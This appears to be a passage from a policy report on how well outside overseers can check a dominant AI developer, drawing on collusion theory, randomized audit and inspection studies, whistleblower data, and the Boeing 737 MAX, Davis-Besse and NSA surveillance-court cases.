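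The solution fails when the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so both gain if the engineer leaves faults out and they share what the worker saves. In Tirole's starkest version, the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. No payment would get her the truth, so she would not hire an engineer. Tirole expected the secret rewards to be mostly something other than money. As evidence, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that managers struggled to learn from the foremen what was happening in the workshops.

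An AI company can offer an evaluator more than money, such as a future job, a research collaboration, or an invitation to return and evaluate the next model. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return is already receiving something valuable, even if both sides are honest.

The public could outbid the company by rewarding inspectors for damaging reports. A developer facing a $400 million fine would pay up to that amount to suppress a report. Suppose it pays in favours, which are so inefficient that each dollar it spends is worth only one cent to the inspector. The public would then have to offer the inspector slightly more than $4 million for the report. If the fine doubles, the reward has to double too. Rewards this large also tempt inspectors to exaggerate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions research in which rewarding inspectors changed the rate of violations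 in unexpected directions.

Another option is to pay the supervisor according to results the owner can observe. Tirole found that this can restore the supervisor's usefulness, though a supervisor who dislikes risk will want higher pay. It suits a workshop better than an AI company, where the most important result is a catastrophe that may never happen, or may happen too late for the supervisor's pay to be cut. Tirole also thought that long relationships make collusion easier, which could explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants. Rotation would be a problem for AI oversight because it would regularly replace the few people who have learned how a company's systems work. Organisations can also bind supervisors with impersonal rules, but they then lose the supervisors' judgement.

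Collusion can begin before an inspector has found anything to report. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop looking. They find that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion when inspection is cheap and likely to find something. Inspecting a frontier AI model is expensive and may not give a clear answer, so the risk probably matters there. This collusion is also hard to prove, because an inspector who never asked for the training logs has not written anything false.

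### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can learn about a breach through inspection or from other people's complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress watches government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, make accusations and seek remedies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for medical care, and Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

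McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians sensibly prefer fire alarms. As Magazinnik explains in her lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process*, other people do the monitoring, and legislators spend their time on problems that voters care about and can take credit for fixing them. On this view, a Congress that seems to be neglecting its agencies may be controlling them quite well. The political scientist Rachel Potter objects that agencies act before anyone checks them and can use procedure to their own advantage. An AI developer also acts first, by deciding who gets to know about a new model.

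Nobody outside an AI company feels the effects of a research model when it starts work, whereas patients and their families notice when a hospital makes them wait. Fire alarms about such a model therefore have to come from employees, contractors or well-informed rivals. Police patrols can work without these tips, but the inspectors then have to guess where to look. The auditor who checked 8 controls out of 20 had a 32% chance of finding a given fault, and would have had an 80% chance if an employee had told her which control to check.

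Alarms are useful only if people believe them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, study the people who raise them, whom they call "sentinels" and who have their own interests. Students complain to a professor about a grade that is too low but never about one that is too high, and clients of a public agency behave the same way. (Employees with shares in an AI company may have the opposite bias, since they profit when recklessness pays off.) In elections, the most informative sentinels can be the challengers who want the incumbent's job, but only when voters can check the accusation with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls it fake and many voters ignore it.

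A dominant developer has no challenger of this kind, which leaves only employees to raise the alarm, and outsiders find it extremely hard to check employees' claims about a secret model. An overseer who receives such a claim needs the right to inspect the developer, so a system that relies on complaints (fire alarms) still needs direct inspection (police patrols).

Cameron and Gordon also describe how disagreement within a body can alert its overseer. American appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges, and the Supreme Court has time to review very few of their decisions. If two judges depart from the Supreme Court's doctrine, the third can alert it by publishing a dissent. The dissenter has seen the whole case, and the majority cannot sack her. She cannot veto the decision, so this check is weaker than internal pluralism, but it gives an outside overseer the information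 it lacks. A safety board that could publish its disagreements with the chief executive might do the same for an AI regulator. The board would have to be selective, because a higher court learns to ignore a judge who dissents over every small deviation.

### One overseer or several

If one overseer misses too many breaches, a natural response is to add more overseers. If each has an independent 30% chance of finding a breach, the chance that at least one finds it is 51% with two overseers and 66% with three.

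Overseers' chances of finding a breach may not be independent, since overseers often rely on the same documents, tests and company staff. Suppose that half of all breaches leave no trace in anything the company shows to outsiders, and that each overseer independently finds 60% of the rest. One overseer then finds 30% of all breaches, two find 42%, three find 47%, and no number of them can find more than half.

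Overseers may also leave the work to each other. Suppose each one wants somebody to investigate, but the burden of investigating is half as large as the benefit it gets from the result. A lone overseer would investigate every time. With two, each is tempted to wait for the other. If they cannot coordinate, then in the symmetric equilibrium each investigates half the time, and a quarter of the time nobody does. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and the chance that nobody investigates rises as the group grows.

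| Overseers | Breaches found, independent overseers | Breaches found, shared blind spot | Chance that nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 46% |

The problem in the last column is the easiest to fix, because a legislature can give each overseer its own duties and deadlines. Staggering inspections also helps. A second annual inspector halves the wait for the next inspection if the two visit six months apart, but does not shorten it if they visit in the same week. The blind spot is harder to reduce, because it shrinks only if some overseer sees evidence the others do not.

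Several overseers are also harder to corrupt, as long as each can see the evidence and report it alone, because the company then has to win over all of them. In the earlier example, the public had to offer one inspector about $4 million to outbid the company. With two inspectors, about $2 million each would be enough, because the company would have to split the same sum between them. The benefit disappears if the inspectors trust each other enough to bargain with the company as a group, or if one of them only reads the other's summary.

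Adding overseers also adds chances for error. If any one of three overseers can block a project, and each independently blocks 5% of safe projects by mistake, together they block about 14% of them. If all three must agree to block a project, a dangerous one goes ahead whenever any overseer misses the problem or sides with the company.

Adding an insider can expose more breaches than adding a second outside overseer, even if the insider finds fewer alone. Suppose an employee would report only 20% of breaches, but is as likely to report those hidden from outsiders as any others. An outside overseer exposes 30%. Together they expose 44%, slightly more than two overseers would. Two overseers and an employee expose 54%, more than any number of overseers could expose by themselves. Under unified command, though, the leaders can push the employee's reporting rate towards zero by choosing who works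 on the model and who keeps their job.

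## Experiments and statistics on audits and inspections

The probabilities in those examples are made up, but researchers have measured real ones in factories, villages and ordinary workplaces. In the best studies, overseers checked a randomly chosen group, so any later difference between that group and the others probably came from the checking. None of the studies involved an AI company or removed an organisation's internal checks to see whether outside ones could replace them, so they offer only indirect evidence on that question.

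### When the company picks its own auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

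For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in their sample to a new system. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

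Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

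The old system resembles Tirole's workshop, where the inspector and the worker both gain from hiding faults. Before the trial began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the system had been running for thirteen years.

More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty only when pollution was far above the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit,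 it did so more than 70% of the time.

The reform had gaps. Each year roughly 30% of the plants that seemed to owe an audit did not submit one. Some had closed or were exempt, but others took their chances with the penalty, and the researchers suspect that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely to stay away. The trial also changed several things at once, so nobody can be sure which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues warn that over more than two years the engineers might start colluding with the auditors too. (A later section covers who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI companies.)

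### Choosing where to look

An overseer with a bigger budget could inspect more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

The regulator normally concentrates on the factories it suspects. It might visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants get less than one visit a year. The random visits in the experiment found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

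If the same ratio held elsewhere, an overseer that lost all its clues about where to look would need three times as many inspections to achieve the same benefit. With a single dominant developer, the overseer already knows which company to inspect, but it still has to decide which teams, models and records to examine.

Random inspections can still improve safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. Levine (2012) described these results to Congress in testimony with the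 same title.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because companies' own records can mislead. Inspectors often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and require the firm to keep it properly, so the firm then looks more dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that reports more incidents after an inspection might just be keeping better records.

The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment and payroll did not fall measurably either, though the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8% or a rise of about 9%. This is some evidence against Hamilton's fear that outside checks make an organisation slow. But these inspectors visited occasionally and asked for repairs, and a board that must approve each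 new model before the company uses it would interfere much more.

A much larger study of federal inspections covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces inspectors actually visited, over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a result that strong would still occur about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures treats it as suggestive. About a quarter of the workplaces not chosen for inspection were inspected within three years anyway, which makes the effect look smaller than it was.

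Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated the reduction at 9% over five years, close to the Californian figure. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors to the workplaces where a visit would help most.

### When everyone expects an audit

Much misconduct continues even when inspection is certain. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with government money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected some villages to be told before building began that they would definitely be audited.

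To find out how much money went missing, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the materials had cost. Other staff checked local prices and wages. The difference between this estimate and what the village said it had spent averaged 24%. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% of the money still disappeared.

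One likely reason is that the auditors went through all the accounts but mostly found faulty paperwork and very rarely found proof of theft. Prosecutions were also rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. The audits may also have changed the form of corruption, since officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. An AI developer under inspection could similarly move risky work to wherever inspectors look least.

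Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced the total amount missing by a statistically detectable amount. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay. The invitations did not reduce the amount missing from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending.

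The comment forms reduced losses only when schools distributed them without the village government's involvement. When village leaders handled the forms, they could give them to their supporters. A confidential reporting line that runs through the chief executive's office would have the same weakness.

### Explaining a decision to someone else

Oversight might also make leaders think harder before they act, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgement. The standard review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask,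 and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decision than about a particular result.

People who must answer to an audience whose views they know find it easy to agree with those views. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive and more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action.

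A chief executive who answers to a familiar regulator meets few of these conditions. The regulator's published rules and past decisions show what it will accept. If it first asks about the research model when the model is already in use, the chief executive has a decision to defend. Because the regulator knows less than the company, it may not notice weak reasoning, and a chief executive who thinks it doesn't understand the work may not take its questions seriously. The company will probably get better at explaining its decisions, but the decisions themselves won't improve.

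Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes laboratory tasks, but *Do the Right Thing* reports a test with working professionals. In a simulated meeting for staff of several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led participants to stress the information that would please the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate. A chief executive answers to investors as well as regulators, and the investors may be easier to please with good news about research speed.

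Overseers can improve on this by demanding the company's reasoning before the model starts work, and by drawing reviewers from a varied pool so that the company cannot predict their opinions. They can still follow the advice from the inspection game to commit in advance to a rate of inspection, because they can announce how often they will come without revealing what they will ask. However, companies have a fair claim to know what standard they must meet, and reviewers who are too unpredictable would seem arbitrary.

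Tetlock and Mellers, who wrote about intelligence analysts, also compare judging people by their methods with judging them by their results. Methods can turn into rituals that people perform to impress their superiors. People can also manipulate results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, managers earned bonuses only if profits grew, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that rewarding accuracy can encourage dissenters, because they know the organisation will reward them if they turn out to be right. Under unified command, though, the boss they contradicted decides whether they get that reward.

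When safe and dangerous cases look alike, pressure to be accurate also cannot help people tell them apart, so stronger accountability mainly changes which mistakes they make. A chief executive who expects blame for accidents will stop more safe projects, while one who expects blame for delays will allow more dangerous ones. Thinking harder will not restrain a leader who wants to misuse the company, because he already knows what he is doing.

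### Who discovers wrongdoing

When companies hide something, outsiders often learn of it from employees. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of the discoveries, the press with 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets with 13%. Auditors found 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency responsible for policing such fraud, found 7%.

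Employees did better than any of these other groups, but 17% is far from a majority, so on its face the study shows that outsiders can find a lot without them. The figure probably understates how much outsiders would need insiders to learn about an unreleased AI model. Some of the journalists and regulators probably started from an employee's tip. Other outsiders who exposed frauds, such as financial analysts, could work from published accounts and share prices, which might not reflect a model that never leaves the company.

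*Occupational Fraud 2024* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2024) gives newer figures for a wider range of fraud. It analysed 1,921 cases that the association's members had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and employees supplied about half of the tips. External audits uncovered 3%. However, most of the cases involved staff stealing from their employers, which leaders usually want to catch. Employees take a bigger risk by speaking up when the leaders themselves are at fault.

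Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees who exposed fraud often paid for it. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was known, the person reported being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Rewards seem to help. In healthcare, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can often sue on its behalf and keep part of the money, employees exposed 41% of frauds. In other industries they exposed 14%. (The legal protection of whistleblowers at AI companies comes up in a later section.)

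All these figures cover only wrongdoing that somebody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They based this estimate on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors with strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts. Nobody knows whether employees would be equally important in exposing the other two-thirds.

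Regulators that carry out their own inspections also rely on outside prompts. According to Levine, American state and federal agencies make about 100,000 workplace safety inspections a year, and about half of them follow a complaint or an accident. Not every complaint comes from an employee, and an accident can alert an agency without anyone taking the risk of speaking up. But an overseer of a dangerous AI model would want to find problems before they cause an accident.

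This weakens the case for replacing internal dissent with outside oversight, since a leader who silences the staff also deprives the overseer of some of its best information. Legal protection for whistleblowers only partly solves the problem, because they must first have seen something wrong. Safety researchers can warn a regulator about a model because their job is to test it for problems. If a company under unified command closes the safety team or stops giving it access to new models, the researchers may have nothing to report even if they are free to speak.

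### How far direct access can replace tips

Supporters of outside oversight can reply that inspectors who see the evidence themselves need informers less, and several of these experiments support them. In Indonesia, Olken's engineers could work out how much material had gone into a road by digging it up, even if no villager would talk, although his team still had to ask villagers what wages the project had paid. In Gujarat, a second set of measurements exposed the false readings. Johnson and colleagues found that sending inspectors to the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as their best method. An AI overseer with its own access to records of computing use, code changes and model permissions could probably do something similar.

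Outside inspection works best when the overseer knows what to measure. The engineers knew where each road was, and the factories had chimneys and drains that the inspectors could test. An overseer with access to one set of computers will not see a model that the company runs on another. Overseers can also have access to records without understanding them. The Indonesian auditors checked all the accounts and found mostly faulty paperwork, while an employee could have told them which receipts were false.

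Inspectors on site may also hear more from staff, since raising a worry with someone in the next room is easier than contacting a government office. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for instance, drew partly on staff interviews. Direct access reduces the need for tips, and it also makes them more likely if employees can talk to inspectors without leadership choosing who speaks or listening in.

### Small factories and a dominant developer

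The experiments offer some support for unified command. The Californian study covered only single-site firms, which had 34 employees on average, so many were probably run by one owner who could overrule everyone else. Outside inspectors made these firms safer without first giving anyone inside a veto. The same may be true of many of the Gujarat factories, which were small or medium-sized.

But these businesses were weak compared with the state. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator had cut off electricity or water at least once to about a tenth of the plants. The Indonesian villages received their money in stages and had to account for each payment before they got the next. A government that depends on a dominant developer's models, or fears losing them to another country, may not be able to threaten the developer in this way. None of the experiments tested oversight of an organisation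 that could threaten its overseer.

The overseers also had clear standards. The Gujarat limit for particles in the air was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer could measure whether a factory exceeded it. There is no comparable limit for deciding when it is safe to let a model write the code that trains its successor. Without one, a disagreement between two inspectors does not show that the first was dishonest, and nobody can pay inspectors according to their accuracy.

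Finally, the harms in these studies recurred, and the authorities could usually repair the damage or at least learn from it. A 9% drop in injuries is a real success when thousands of people are injured every year, but a 9% drop in risk is worth much less when a single failure would be irreversible. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of making a disastrous, irreversible mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If oversight reduces the yearly risk by 9%, as the workplace inspections reduced injuries, the ten-year risk is still about 37%. If it reduces the yearly risk by 30%, roughly the proportional fall in missing money in Indonesia, the ten-year risk is 30%. Even an 80% reduction, which matches the fall in false pollution reports and was the largest effect in any of these trials, would leave a ten-year risk of almost 10%.

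## Outside oversight of powerful organisations before AI

American overseers have had to deal with several organisations that, unlike a small textile plant, could hide a lot from the state and do it a lot of harm. This section covers four of them: an aircraft maker, a nuclear plant operator, an intelligence agency and a software monopoly. Each knew far more about its own work than its overseer did. None of these cases was set up as an experiment, so the evidence comes from court papers, congressional investigations and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments.

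### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft model before American airlines can fly it. This gives the agency a power to block, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board. But at Boeing, the FAA leaves much of the checking to "authorized representatives", who have permission to approve designs on the agency's behalf but remain employed and paid by Boeing.

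The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and kept pushing the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions.

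The most detailed account of what the FAA knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it in a harsh tone, but they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

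Boeing also had a reason to keep the FAA's attention off MCAS. In 2013, employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

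In March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surfaces more strongly at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Approval is worth much less if the developer can change the system afterwards without telling the overseer, and an AI model is easier to change than an aircraft.

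Part of the information gap was inside Boeing. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called its failure catastrophic. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. There was a single person to blame, as Hamilton wanted, but an overseer who questioned only him would have learned very little.

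Other Boeing employees, who were authorized to act as the FAA's representatives, did raise the right questions. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the committee found that they never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The representatives had the access and knowledge to oversee Boeing's work, but they could not easily veto a design, and they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, which is the arrangement Madison warned against.

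The FAA had a similar problem. Its managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for a different aircraft. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees stay silent. The committee concluded that Boeing had captured the agency. An overseer with one chain of command can suppress dissent just as a company can, so it may need some internal pluralism.

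After the first crash, the FAA sent airlines a safety directive, but deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it did not have the data to justify a grounding. Because the estimate covered the whole life of a large fleet, it did not imply that another crash was likely within months, but a second crash happened about three months later.

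The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Those regulators had authority over their own airspace, so they did not have to wait for the FAA. If a single national regulator oversaw a single AI developer, no other regulator could act when it was slow.

The FAA had ample power. NBC San Diego reported that the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. But the agency used that power unevenly. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. An authorized representative accepted a plan to delay the fix until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the problem until after the first crash. As far as the committee knew, the FAA had imposed no penalty for this by September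 2020.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A developer can therefore comply with the rules and still leave its overseer without important facts, if the rules do not require it to disclose them.

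### Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse

An overseer can avoid relying on a company's employees by putting its own staff on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States. It limits how long each inspector can stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the company. Even so, the inspectors missed a problem that GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of Congress, describes as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

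At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over several years, the acid ate a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel. When the company found the hole in March 2002, only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had started to bulge and crack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If the lid and the backup systems had both failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

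The resident inspectors had many clues. Leakage from unidentified sources rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, repaired a faulty valve, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, well above the old level. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they had to remove boric acid from them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the two inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the report, but told GAO he would not have thought it significant.

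The inspectors had access but lacked the competence to interpret what they saw. They did not know that rust and boric acid could mean the lid was corroding, though the NRC had warned the industry about this kind of corrosion for years. They also compared the leakage with the legal limit of one gallon a minute, when it would have been more useful to compare it with the plant's earlier leakage. An AI overseer that checks only whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold could miss a trend in the same way.

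The NRC's system for deciding where to look made things worse. It rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so the plant got fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings. Choosing where to inspect worked well in Gujarat, but it helps only if the overseer's suspicions are roughly right. The regional office also had unfilled posts and was busy with plants it considered worse. From 2000, new rules kept minor issues out of inspection reports, and the leakage stopped appearing in them.

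Little of what the inspectors knew reached others in the overseer's own organisation. The inspectors had seen all the signs of leakage, but only some regional officials knew of some of them, and the technical specialists who might have understood them heard nothing.

FirstEnergy's records were also wrong. Work orders and later reports indicated that staff had cleaned the lid in 2000, but they had not finished the job. The NRC objected to GAO's draft, arguing that a regulator has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. The corrosion had been going on for years by autumn 2001, and in its written reply the NRC (2004) quoted its own task force's view that better information at that time might have revealed the damage "a few months sooner".

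The best-known dispute about the case concerns a much shorter delay. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February.

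The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called most of the findings unjustified and misleading. He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in waiting until February, that the cracks were within the range they had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the hole.

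Meserve was right that the inspector general had the benefit of hindsight. But GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate, and GAO reported that even this estimate exceeded the risk the agency normally accepts, which the NRC denied. Their dispute was about 47 days, while the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so most of the delay in oversight came from failing to understand the evidence.

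The NRC's fines were weak compared with its power to withhold permission to restart a plant. It could fine a company up to $120,000 per violation per day, and in 28 years it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control-room staff asleep in 1987. But once FirstEnergy had found the hole, the company could not restart Davis-Besse without the NRC's approval, which took two years. The shutdown and repairs cost the company about $640 million, while the maximum fine for one violation lasting those two years would have been about $88 million.

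Despite these failings, outside oversight helped prevent an accident. FirstEnergy found the hole during the inspection the NRC had asked for, while the lining still held. The NRC knew to ask because of the cracks at the other plant, and it could compare 69 reactors of the same general type. An overseer of a dominant AI developer would have no comparable one to learn from.

The resident inspectors were also useful later. In February 2007, according to the NRC, they learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new analysis of the damage for a dispute with its insurer. The analysis suggested that the hole could have formed in a few weeks, which contradicted the company's earlier account to the NRC. Without inspectors at the plant, the NRC might not have heard about this private analysis so soon.

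GAO wanted the NRC to watch for early signs that a company's attitude to safety was worsening. The agency resisted, saying that this would draw it into managing the plants. In the terms used earlier, it feared moving from the power to learn to the power to direct. The NRC says it later changed how it reviews safety culture and gave inspectors more training in spotting leaks and corrosion.

The NRC got about 87% of its 2004 budget from fees on the companies it regulates. But unlike the factories in Gujarat, nuclear operators cannot choose a more lenient regulator or refuse to pay a strict one, so the fees give them little direct control over the NRC.

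### The surveillance court and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications for the American government. In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting it collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone said. The court met in secret and heard only from the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court had to renew its permission about every 90 days.

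This case is the closest of the four to a developer using a secret model for its own research. People outside the agency could not tell when an analyst searched their records, so they could not complain about it. The judges had no inspectors and relied on the agency's description of its own conduct.

Almost all the records concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything, so the court let analysts search the records only with telephone numbers that they had specific, reasonable grounds to link to the targets of terrorism investigations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) explains that this condition failed because the NSA automatically compared incoming records every day with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%) had met the court's condition.

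The NSA had told the court something different. Its first report, in August 2006, said that foreign numbers went on the list only after passing the test, and that domestic numbers had to meet a similar standard. Later reports repeated this. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA explained that the people who reviewed the draft had used the same terms to mean different things, and that no single person at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system.

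If that explanation is right, demanding honesty would not have got the judges the information they lacked, because nobody at the agency could have given them a full and accurate answer. The judges were not entirely convinced, however. Some NSA staff claimed to have thought that the condition covered only records already archived, and the court wrote that this reading "strains credulity".

In this case, the court renewed its permission about ten times while the violations continued, each time relying on an inaccurate description of the programme. Such reviews had almost no chance of uncovering a breach, so more of them would not have helped.

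The NSA committed other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had tested. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then used another 280 untested numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. The court refused to accept new software as proof that the NSA had solved the problem.

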